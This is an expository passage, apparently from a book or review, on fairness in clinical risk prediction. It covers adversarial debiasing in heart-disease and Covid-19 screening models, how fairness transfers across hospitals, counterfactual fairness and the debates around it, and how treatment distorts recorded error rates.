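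In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on which patients are in the test set. They used a dataset of 768 Pima women and measured the gap in sensitivity between the best- and worst-served of three age groups. In their main test, adversarial training raised sensitivity among women over 50 from 56% to 78%. That group had only nine women with diabetes, so the improvement came from two more correct predictions. Sensitivity among women under 30 fell, and the overall gap widened from 10 to 22 percentage points.

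The researchers repeated the analysis with five other random splits of the data. The gap narrowed in three, widened in one and stayed the same in one. On average it fell from 33 to 30 percentage points, a change much smaller than the variation between splits. The study also has flaws. The researchers chose λ using the test data, and they compared a neural network trained against an adversary with a simple regression, so the differences may not be due to the adversary. But small groups are common in hospital data. The Stanford test set had about 24 events among Black patients, and Pfohl and colleagues report results from only one split.

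## Adversarial training for Covid-19 screening

Pfohl and colleagues at Stanford tested their heart-disease models only on patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a similar pair of networks in Oxford to detect Covid-19 and also tested them at three other English hospital groups. The Stanford study had applied an adversarial method to a clinical task, and to an attribute with more than two groups, four years earlier, but Yang, Soltan and colleagues believed that nobody had yet published either.

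### Screening in the emergency department

During the pandemic, emergency departments had to decide where to send patients before a laboratory test could confirm or rule out Covid-19. Patients with no sign of the disease went to a "green" pathway and possible cases to an "amber" one. The model had to choose between the two. A wrong choice could put a contagious patient among uninfected ones or an uninfected patient among possible cases.

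The predictor has 26 inputs, all routine measurements. Six are vital signs, such as temperature and oxygen saturation. The rest are blood results, including white cell counts, liver and kidney function, and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Neither ethnicity nor hospital is an input.

The researchers used 114,957 emergency attendances at Oxford from before the pandemic as uninfected examples, since nobody could have had the disease then. The infected examples were 701 attendances from the first wave with a positive laboratory test, each matched to 20 uninfected patients of similar age. Using pre-pandemic patients makes the labels reliable, but it means the two groups differ in date as well as infection. Anything else that changed at Oxford in early 2020, such as which people came to the hospital, could have helped the model tell the groups apart. The later tests guard against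 this because they include infected and uninfected patients from the same period.

Both networks are small. As at Stanford, the adversary receives the predicted risk and the true outcome, which targets equalized odds. The predictor's objective has one new term, in the middle:

minimize L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A

L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's, and α plays the same role as λ. The researchers added the middle term to steer the early stages of training, and expected it to approach zero as L_A grew. But an adversary that ignores the score and guesses from Oxford's ethnic mix has an average error of about 0.7. L_A can't grow much beyond that, so the middle term stays at roughly one and a half times L_P. The term therefore more than doubles the weight on accuracy, even late in training, which may be one reason adversarial training changed the results so little.

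### Why hide ethnicity and hospital

Of the pre-pandemic patients at Oxford, 82% were White, 2.4% South Asian and 1.2% Black, and 12% had no recorded ethnicity. The 701 infected patients included only 25 Black and 22 South Asian people. Poor performance on groups this small adds little to the average error that a network is trained to minimize. Yang and colleagues also mention privacy, since a model that encodes ethnicity could help someone identify a patient in a region where few people share that ethnicity. They acknowledge that ethnicity can reflect living conditions and location, which affect the real risk of infection.

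Hospitals use different blood analyzers and record data differently, so a network may detect signs of a particular hospital instead of the disease. The researchers plotted the infected patients on a map that places similar records close together, and found a separate cluster of Oxford patients. Oxford supplied cases from both waves, so the cluster could also reflect the dates of the cases. The false alarms are more direct evidence that sites differ. At the same threshold, the models trained at Oxford wrongly flagged about 18% of uninfected patients in Bedfordshire and 33–37% in Portsmouth.

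### Results at the four hospital groups

The researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of infections. They then compared an ordinary network with one trained to hide ethnicity.

| Hospital group | Infected / tested | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, adversarial | Sensitivity of the two models | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 2,012 / 22,857 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 84.4–86.0% | 98.0% |
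| Portsmouth | 2,005 / 37,896 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 85.7–86.1% | 98.8% |
| Birmingham | 439 / 10,293 | 0.867 | 0.864 | 84.7–86.8% | 99.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 144 / 1,177 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 84.7–85.4% | 97.5% |

Both models fell slightly short of the 90% target everywhere. The negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative result who are free of the disease. Yang and colleagues report values above 98%. The table's values, calculated from the published error rates and each group's infection rate, are about the same for both models and slightly below 98% in Bedfordshire, where 12% of patients were infected. High values are easier to reach when a disease is uncommon. In Birmingham, a negative result lowered a patient's chance of infection from 4.3% to 0.9%.

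The researchers measured equalized odds by calculating the standard deviation of sensitivity across ethnic groups, and did the same for the false positive rate. A standard deviation of zero would mean that all groups had the same rate. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Hospital group | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, adversarial | False positives, ordinary | False positives, adversarial |
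|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 9.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

The researchers conclude that adversarial training demonstrably improved equalized odds. For missed infections, this is true only at Oxford, where the variation between ethnic groups fell by 42%, compared with 1 or 2% at the other three sites. For false alarms, the only sizable improvement was in Birmingham, and Portsmouth had none.

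Even these changes are uncertain, because the standard deviation gives every ethnic group the same weight, however small. In Bedfordshire, the two models detected 122 and 123 of the 144 infected patients, so a single patient could account for the whole change in sensitivity. Oxford's second wave included 51 Chinese patients, of whom four or five would have been infected at the average rate. One more correct prediction among those infected would have raised the sensitivity for that group by over 20 percentage points. The researchers give no confidence intervals for the fairness measures.

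In a second experiment, the researchers pooled the data from all four hospital groups, trained on 80% of it, and hid the hospital instead of ethnicity. On the other 20%, sensitivity was 87.6% for the ordinary network and 87.8% for the adversarial one, and the negative predictive value was above 99% for both. The variation between hospitals fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points for sensitivity and from 5.3 to 4.8 for false positives. Bedfordshire contributed only about 30 infected patients to this test. More importantly, all four groups supplied training data, so the experiment could not test whether predictions work at a hospital the network has never seen, which is the main reason to hide the hospital.

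### Recovering a hidden attribute

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a network's internal representation may still contain a demographic attribute even when an adversary's accuracy at predicting it falls to the level of guessing. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user. Each network first turned the message into a list of numbers, its internal representation, which the adversary used to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and adversarial training brought the adversary close to that level.

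The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its representations. The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same messages.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | New classifier's accuracy, ordinary network | New classifier's accuracy, adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
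| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new classifier has an easier task than the adversary had, because the network is now frozen and the remaining clues no longer change. During training, the representation changes after each of the adversary's updates, so a clue that has just become useful may stop working. The adversary's low accuracy may therefore mean only that it has not yet adapted to the latest changes. Elazar and Goldberg found that some of the remaining clues were rare words associated with one group, which probably appeared too seldom for training to neutralize them.

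Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten, the network could not learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers to check every adversarially trained network with a separate classifier, preferably on new data.

Adversarial training can also fail to remove information about patients from medical networks. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used it to hide patients' sex in networks that analyze chest X-rays. New classifiers still recovered sex from the representation with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that predict age, and attributes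 such failures to overly simple adversaries or to correlation between the hidden trait and the outcome.

A representation that reveals sex does not prove that the final prediction is unfair. In Parikh and colleagues' ordinary network for edema (fluid in the lungs), sex could be recovered with an AUROC of 0.98 from the representation but only 0.61 from the predicted risk, among patients with the same diagnosis. The Covid-19 adversary used only the predicted risk and the outcome, so there was much less information to remove. Yang and colleagues report no test with a new classifier. Such a test could have found differences between ethnic groups at other thresholds.

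Parikh and colleagues also tried another method, which reshapes the representation so that women and men with the same diagnosis have similar distributions. It reduced the equalized odds gap for edema from 0.10 to 0.02 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.01. But the gap between the sexes in average over- or underprediction grew from 1 to 7 percentage points, as one would expect given the conflict between equalized odds and calibration.

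### Fairness at other hospitals

Infection rates differ between hospitals and change from month to month. Parikh and colleagues prove that equalized odds achieved by matching patients with the same outcome can still hold when infection rates change, because error rates are calculated separately for infected and uninfected patients. Demographic parity does not hold, because each group's overall distribution of scores includes both infected and uninfected patients and shifts as more people fall ill. The proof assumes that the distribution of symptoms and test results stays the same among each group's infected patients and among its uninfected patients. A different blood analyzer, a new variant or a vaccination campaign could break that assumption.

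Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how well fairness transfers to X-rays from other places. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes and six training algorithms, with various settings. They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness mainly by the gap between groups in the share of ill patients the network missed.

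In Boston, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrections, including adversarial training, closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the correlation was positive but weak.

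The researchers traced one such failure in a network trained on X-rays from California. On California X-rays, it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost equal rates. On Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which made the network unfair because the increase was larger for women.

A developer usually has to choose a network without data from the hospitals that will use it. The researchers compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, considering only networks with a good AUROC in Boston. Choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about the protected attribute worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Among the six algorithms, adversarial training in which the adversary was not given the outcome had the smallest average gap on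 the outside datasets. This is surprising because such training targets demographic parity rather than equal error rates.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Parikh and colleagues, who found that the same kind of adversary left sex almost fully recoverable. One difference is that Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured recovery with a simple linear classifier, and Parikh and colleagues found that more complex classifiers could recover information that linear ones missed. Parikh and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may help by weakening demographic signals rather than removing them. Either way, the selection rule is a reasonable default for a developer with no outside data. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate the certainty of the evidence for this rule because they come from repeatedly resampling the same 42 combinations.

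Corrections other than adversarial training have also transferred unreliably. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, predicted which patients with heart failure would die in the hospital. They trained models on patients from Boston, or on Stanford patients from 2016 to 2019, and tested them on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024. They gave small racial groups more influence by weighting their records more heavily, copying them or generating artificial ones. None of these methods consistently improved the AUROC within groups. At a threshold of 50%, artificial records helped some models trained at Stanford detect 4 to 13 percentage points more of the deaths in some groups, but not when the researchers chose the threshold for accuracy.

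In the same study, an established US risk equation for these patients detected none of the deaths in any racial group. Its miss rate was therefore equal across groups, at 100%, but its accuracy was still at least 93% because most patients survived.

Retraining at the new site may not solve the problem either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) tested a model of prolonged opioid use in the US Veterans Health Administration. Retraining raised the AUROC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with previous opioid exposure and those with other severe illnesses. Each hospital would need to check error rates among its own patients, and many will have too few patients to do so reliably. Bedfordshire's 144 infected patients, for example, probably included only about four Black people and nine South Asian people.

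## Counterfactual fairness for hospital stay and death

The adversarial models at Stanford and Oxford were trained for equalized odds, which compares average error rates between groups. A model can meet that standard and still treat individual patients differently because of their race or sex, as long as the differences cancel out. Counterfactual fairness requires a model to give each patient the same prediction it would have given if the patient's race or sex had been different. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea into clinical prediction, with models of long hospital stays and of deaths in hospital.

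### From a patient to a counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of equations that show how each variable depends on its causes. Some of these causes are unmeasured background factors, written U.

Take an invented example with one hidden variable and one lab value. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level can mean kidney damage, but men also tend to have higher levels because they have more muscle. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let U be kidney damage in standard deviations from the average, and let X be creatinine in milligrams per deciliter:

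X = 0.7 + 0.2A + 0.3U

A man has a creatinine of 1.5. To find what it would have been if he had been a woman, a researcher goes through three steps:

1. Infer the hidden background. Since 1.5 = 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3U, his U is 2.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U at 2.
3. Recompute. X = 0.7 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.3.

His female counterfactual has equally damaged kidneys but a creatinine of 1.3.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this procedure into a fairness criterion. Let Ŷ with the subscript A←a′ be the prediction after the attribute changes from a to a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with inputs x and attribute a, and for every other value a′,

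P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person. What the data reveal about that person's U stays fixed, and only the attribute and its effects change.

Now suppose the chance of a long stay is 20% for average kidneys and rises by 6 percentage points with each unit of U, and that sex has no other effect. The man's true risk is 32%, and so is his counterfactual's. In a population that is half men, a regression on creatinine alone would predict 32.6% for him and 29.0% for her, so leaving sex out of the inputs makes the predictions unfair. A regression on both creatinine and sex would subtract the extra 0.2 in men's creatinine and predict 32% for both. Kusner and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear model with the same causal structure.

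The easiest way to meet the criterion is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. A medical record contains few of those, so a developer usually has to infer U and predict from it. Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from a hidden variable they called knowledge. The typical error was about 6% higher than that of a model that used race, sex and test scores directly.

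### Why the outcome stays fixed

Old age makes a patient more likely to die in hospital. If age is a protected attribute, Kusner and colleagues' criterion of counterfactual fairness requires a model to give an 80-year-old the same predicted risk as the patient's 25-year-old counterfactual, who has the same hidden background but is much less likely to die. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence and consider even a perfect prediction unfair if a protected attribute causes the outcome. Their position is reasonable for loan defaults that result from discrimination, but a doctor needs to know which patients may die.

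Pfohl and colleagues start from the benefit to the patient. They assume that errors in both directions do harm, because a patient with an underestimated risk may get too little care and one with an overestimated risk may get unnecessary treatment. On that assumption a perfect predictor is best for everyone, and a fairness criterion should permit it. They therefore compare a patient only with counterfactual versions who have the same outcome:

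P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a} = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a′} = y, A = a)

They call this individual equalized counterfactual odds, because equalized odds also compares people who share an outcome, but does so for groups.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that the original criterion needs no equation for the outcome. The new criterion does need one, to work out whether the counterfactual patient would also have died, and this adds assumptions.

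The new criterion holds the recorded outcome fixed, so it also assumes that this outcome is unbiased. It therefore loses an advantage that Kusner and colleagues wanted, which was the ability to handle biased outcomes such as arrest records from heavily policed neighborhoods. Deaths are recorded reliably, but a patient may stay in the hospital for a week because no nursing home has a free place, and such delays can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to illness.

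### The assumed causes and the generated patients

The researchers used Stanford records of 129,633 adult admissions since 2010, one per patient, each lasting more than 24 hours. The models made their predictions at 11:59 p.m. on the day of admission. As in the heart-disease study, the inputs were mostly yes-or-no variables drawn from each patient's earlier record. There were 368,117 of them. One set of models predicted a stay of seven days or more, which 20.1% of patients had. The other predicted death before discharge, and 2.3% of patients died.

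No one knows the true causal model behind such records, so Pfohl and colleagues assumed a simple one. In their model, the hidden background U and the protected attribute A each influence both the record X and the outcome Y. There are no other influences, so A and U are independent, and X and Y do not affect each other.

Under these assumptions, every difference between racial groups' records counts as an effect of race, even if it comes from where people live or which insurers send patients to Stanford. Independence could also fail because the data include only people the hospital admitted. If members of one group tend to come only when they are gravely ill, race and hidden severity are related among inpatients, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

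To estimate the equations, the researchers used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a patient's record and race into 128 hidden numbers, with some random variation. These numbers represent U. The decoder uses them and the patient's race to reconstruct the record and predict the outcome. During training, one penalty keeps the distribution of the hidden numbers close to a standard bell curve across all patients, and another does the same within each racial group, so that the numbers contain little information about race.

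The three steps are the same as in the creatinine example. The encoder infers a Black patient's hidden numbers, the researcher changes the race to White, and the decoder calculates a new probability of a long stay. The computer then draws the counterfactual outcome at random, using that probability for a yes.

A separate neural network, the predictor, learns to estimate risk from the hidden numbers and race. For each patient, training minimizes the sum of three parts:

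- the error on the patient's real outcome
- λ_CF × the errors on the generated outcomes, one for each other racial group
- λ_CLP × the squared differences between the patient's real and counterfactual scores, counting only the counterfactuals whose outcome matches the real one

The middle part makes the predictor accurate for counterfactual patients too. The last part, counterfactual logit pairing, is a fairness penalty on differences in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 30% to 46%, so small differences between low risks count, which matters for an outcome as rare as death.

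### What fairness by race cost

The ordinary model in the table is a neural network that used the whole record and race. "Remaining difference" is the average of the pairing part before multiplication by λ_CLP, so zero means changing a patient's race never changes the score when the outcome stays the same.

| Pairing penalty (λ_CLP) | AUROC, long stay | Remaining difference, long stay | AUROC, death | Remaining difference, death |
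|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

For long stays, counterfactual fairness lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.851 to about 0.844, and it stayed there however large the penalty was.

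The method made predictions of death much less accurate, and a good part of that loss came before the pairing penalty had any effect. With λ_CLP at zero, the AUROC had already fallen from 0.893 to 0.859. The predictor used only the 128 hidden numbers, which may have lost details that help predict a rare event. The choice of settings may also have contributed, because for each value of λ_CLP the researchers kept the model with the smallest remaining difference, whatever its accuracy. When λ_CLP was zero, that model had λ_CF set to 10. Each patient has one real outcome and five generated ones, so the generated outcomes together had 50 times the weight of the real one.

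A penalty of 0.01 then removed 80% of the remaining difference for deaths and lowered the AUROC by only 0.003. Removing nearly all of the rest lowered the AUROC by another 0.056. A hospital that wanted such a model would probably do best to stop at the small penalty.

The fair models also predicted the probability of death less accurately. The ordinary model had a Brier score of 0.0206, better than the 0.0225 from giving every patient the average risk, but the five fair models scored between 0.0228 and 0.0254. Recalibration might correct some of this.

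With sex as the attribute, the AUROC for death stayed near 0.87 up to a pairing penalty of 1, then fell to 0.76 at a penalty of 10. With age, it fell from 0.869 with no penalty to 0.81 at the highest penalty. The AUROC for long stays again fell only slightly for both attributes.

The drop in AUROC for predicting long stays differed slightly across racial groups. At the highest penalty, AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.823 for Black patients, the largest drop of any group, and from 0.847 to 0.837 for White patients. The test set contained only about 520 Black patients, so the difference between these drops could easily be due to chance.

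### The direction of the bias

The researchers also used the generated patients to measure the direction of a model's bias. Among patients whose outcome stayed the same, with no pairing penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other group lowered the predicted chance of a long stay on average, and changing another patient's race to Black raised it. Modest penalties removed most of this difference.

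Whether this bias would hurt Black patients depends on how the hospital uses the score. Black patients might get help sooner if staff respond to a high score by arranging home care early, but they might lose access to care if the hospital uses the score to avoid patients expected to have long stays. Pfohl and colleagues did not study either use.

They suggest that the measurement indicates the bias of a model developed in the standard way. That is doubtful, because the model they measured gave generated outcomes 50 times the weight of real ones. Its tendency to predict longer stays for Black patients may largely reflect what the autoencoder had learned. That tendency had some basis in the data, since 23.9% of Black patients had long stays, the highest rate of any racial group.

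A similar pattern appeared for deaths among patients of unknown race, 7.2% of whom died, more than three times the overall rate. Some may have been too ill to answer questions at registration. A counterfactual that sets a patient's race to "unknown" changes the hospital's paperwork, and it is hard to see how that could cause a death. In the Stanford heart-disease data, by contrast, patients of unknown race had unusually few events.

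### Counterfactuals that data cannot check

Pfohl and colleagues used the same autoencoder to train their fair models and to measure the models' fairness. They acknowledge that the fairness result holds only under that learned model. A different causal model could fit the records equally well and imply different counterfactual patients, so a predictor that passes their test may still be unfair.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) uses an example to show how serious this problem is. Suppose a lab value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, and a patient in one group has a value of 2. Let ρ be the correlation between the values a person would have in the two groups. The patient's counterfactual value then has a mean of 2ρ and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

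| ρ | Mean counterfactual value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each person belongs to one group, so no dataset contains both values for the same person, and all three rows fit the same data perfectly. Even randomly assigning people to groups could not distinguish between the three rows. The creatinine equation avoided this problem only by assuming that a man and his female counterfactual have the same U, which means setting ρ to 1.

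Park, Yang and Icard (2026) point out in *Counterfactual spaces* that standard causal models build in this assumption by definition. They propose a mathematical framework in which the real and counterfactual worlds can share all, some or none of their background. The framework makes the assumption visible, but a hospital cannot use it to determine which degree of sharing is right.

Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of a causal model conjectures that researchers should revise as new data arrive. They also argue that avoiding counterfactuals has drawbacks. A criterion that concerns only average effects could hold even if a model strongly favored half of a group and strongly disfavored the other half, and denying that this is happening is also a counterfactual claim.

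Their argument supports stating assumptions openly, but it gives a hospital little reason to rely on one set of assumptions about 368,117 inputs. Pfohl and colleagues themselves present the Stanford models as a proof of concept.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness leads to the same predictions as demographic parity, a much simpler rule. If they are right, the causal modeling it requires is hardly worth the trouble.

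One half of their argument starts with a counterfactually fair predictor, meaning that changing a person's group leaves that person's prediction unchanged. All differences between predictions therefore come from the hidden background. If the hidden background has the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too, which is demographic parity.

The other half starts with a predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define the hidden variable as this predictor's output, then define a new predictor that returns the hidden variable. Changing the group doesn't change the new predictor's output, because the hidden variable stays fixed by definition. The new predictor is therefore counterfactually fair, and it makes the same predictions as the old one.

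They also compared methods on the law school data. One of their simple rules takes a student's percentile within their own group and assigns the score at that percentile of the whole population. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the hidden-knowledge method of Kusner and colleagues, and both satisfied demographic parity. Another causal method had a lower error, 0.908, but clearly failed demographic parity.

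Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, replied that the second half of the argument is wrong. A hidden variable in a causal model should represent an actual cause of the data, and calling a predictor's output a hidden variable does not make it a cause. In the lab-value example, a score equal to the lab value satisfies demographic parity because both groups have the same distribution. But if ρ is 0.5, the patient with a score of 2 would have had a score of about 1 in the other group, so the score is not counterfactually fair.

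Silva accepts the first half only in a special case. If race is protected, age is not, and one racial group is older on average, a counterfactually fair score may use age because race does not cause it. The groups will then have different distributions of scores. Criteria that block only some effects of an attribute can also violate demographic parity.

Silva is right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ. Rosenblatt and Witter partly concede this by citing a proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their own result relies on choosing the model afterwards, which no hospital concerned with real causes should do. The part of their argument that Silva accepts still matters in practice. When the hidden background is independent of the attribute, as in the Stanford model, full counterfactual fairness implies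 demographic parity.

Pfohl and colleagues consider demographic parity unsuitable for clinical prediction. Holding the outcome fixed should have avoided it, but their training method may produce it anyway. The predictor uses the hidden numbers and race, but not the outcome. For any set of hidden numbers, the real and generated outcomes will sometimes match, so the pairing part can reach zero only if the predictor ignores race among patients with the same hidden numbers. For deaths, about 95% of pairs should match simply because so few patients die.

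A predictor that ignores race uses only the hidden numbers, which the autoencoder's training pushed toward the same distribution in every group, so its scores would also have nearly the same distribution in every group. Holding the outcome fixed affects how much each pair counts during training, but with a very large penalty, the model should be much the same without this condition. Similar score distributions across groups could help explain the loss of accuracy for deaths with age as the attribute, since 3.6% of patients aged 65 and over died, compared with 0.7% of those under 45.

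### Whether race can be a cause

In the creatinine example, it is fairly clear what changes when a man becomes a woman, but it is harder to say what would change if a patient's race were different. Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a cause must be changeable in principle, and that race is not because it is tied to ancestry, appearance, upbringing and treatment by others. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), as summarized by Rosenblatt and Witter, conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on an incoherent theory of social categories.

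Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a collection of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers have changed the race an employer perceives by randomly assigning names to job applications. Silva more bluntly calls the objection a "zombie". Race has many aspects, but that does not rule out some of them having effects.

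This reply works well for discrimination by a particular person at a particular moment. If triage nurses respond to a patient's appearance, it makes sense to ask how they would have treated the same patient with a different appearance. The patient would still have the same diagnoses and past prescriptions, because those came before triage.

The Stanford autoencoder makes a far larger change. It treats the whole medical history as an effect of race, so its counterfactual patient has lived a different life, perhaps with another income, neighborhood and insurer. Both counterfactual questions can be meaningful, but they have different answers. A hospital would need to decide which one its fairness criterion should address, and that choice is easy to miss when a causal graph represents race as a single variable.

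### Effects that a model should keep

Some effects of sex and age are biological, and a doctor would want a model to use them. At Stanford, 16.7% of women and 24.5% of men had long stays. Childbirth probably explains part of the gap, because it brings many healthy women into the hospital for a few days. A model that had to ignore every effect of sex would lose this information.

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) propose blocking only the unfair effects. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate programs rejected women more often than men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They consider this effect of sex through choice of department fair, but would consider a direct effect of sex on the decision unfair.

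Their method infers each person's hidden background, then recomputes only the variables that the attribute affects through unfair paths. In an invented example, sex affects a hormone level through biology, and it affects the number of heart tests because doctors order one fewer for women than for men with the same symptoms. The corrected model adds one test to each woman's record and leaves her hormone level unchanged. If each recorded test raises the predicted risk by 3 percentage points, her predicted risk rises by that amount. An earlier method averaged over every variable that unfair paths affect, which also discarded useful information about the individual.

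Path-specific fairness suits medicine better than a ban on all effects of the protected attribute, but it requires more knowledge, because someone has to label each path as fair or unfair and estimate its size. Pfohl and colleagues could not have applied it with their causal graph, which has a single arrow from the attribute to the whole record. Some variables are also hard to divide. A high blood pressure reading may reflect age, poverty, missed treatment and the stress of discrimination all at once.

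Unfair causes can also put patients in real danger. If poverty or poor earlier care makes a patient more likely to die, that patient needs closer monitoring, and a score that removes the effect will lead to less monitoring. Silva considers a version of this problem the more fundamental criticism of counterfactual fairness. A fair score from a bank does not protect a business owner from prejudiced customers, and the owner may end up in debt. He proposes that institutions share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds that cover part of the loss. This proposal is weaker in a hospital, where the harm is death or injury and the more useful response to a high risk is usually more care.

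### Uncertain graphs and proxy audits

With only ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, 2025) propose checking a model against many plausible graphs instead of one. They draw repeated random samples from the data, use an algorithm to find graphs that fit each sample, and discard any graph that contradicts expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, they generate every person's counterfactual and count how often the model's decision changes. The spread of these counts shows how much the fairness result depends on the graph.

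They tested this on artificial data with one protected attribute and two other inputs. With no expert knowledge, the search produced 327 graphs, including repeats, and a random forest's counterfactual scores had an average variance of 0.028 between graphs. Specifying that the attribute comes before the other inputs reduced the number of graphs to 109 and the variance to 0.018. But when the researchers ruled out any effect of the attribute on one input, the variance fell to 0.002. A narrow range can come from a strong assumption, and it is little evidence that the assumption is true. The method also leaves out the uncertainty in Silva's example, because it calculates a single exact counterfactual within each graph.

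*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) extends the criterion to models that predict a range of likely values, such as a stay of three to six days. Its method combines a measure of fit across all versions of the person's protected attribute, so the range is the same for each version. This guarantee requires a causal model that lets one recover the hidden background exactly, as in the creatinine equation. The Stanford autoencoder does not meet that condition because it adds random variation to its hidden numbers.

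*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes an audit for clinical risk models that does not use a causal graph. The auditor takes one group's proxies, the inputs that carry information about a protected attribute, shifts them toward the average of a reference group, and observes how the predictions change. A large change suggests that the model relies on proxies, while a small one points toward errors in the recorded outcomes. Roy and colleagues chose this method because the causal graph behind health records is rarely known, and they do not claim that it is a causal test.

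They tested the audit on artificial patients, for whom they knew the true source of each disparity. With the right list of proxies, the audit identified the source in all 144 controlled cases. With the wrong list, it recognized none of the 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. A real hospital would have to guess the list, and some proxies are as hard to guess as the wording in the nursing notes that Adam and colleagues studied.

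## Counterfactual error rates when patients are treated

The counterfactual patients in the Stanford models differed from the real patients in race, sex or age. Other researchers leave the patient unchanged and ask what would have happened without treatment. This question arises whenever doctors act on a risk score, because if a warning leads to treatment that works, the predicted event never happens and the warning looks like a mistake.

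Suppose a score flags 100 patients and doctors treat all of them. Without treatment, 60 would have had the event, and treatment prevents half of those events. The records then show 30 events and 70 apparent false alarms. Only 40 of the 70 are real false alarms, and the other 30 were correct warnings of events that treatment prevented.

### How unequal treatment distorts error rates

This matters for fairness because some groups are treated more often than others. Take two groups of 500 patients. In each, 80 would have the event if untreated, and the score flags 60 of those 80 along with 40 other patients. Doctors treat every flagged patient in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

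| | Group 1 (flagged patients treated) | Group 2 (nobody treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event recorded | 30 | 60 |
| Flagged, no event recorded | 70 | 40 |
| Not flagged, event recorded | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no event recorded | 380 | 380 |
| Recorded false negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 70/450 = 15.6% | 40/420 = 9.5% |

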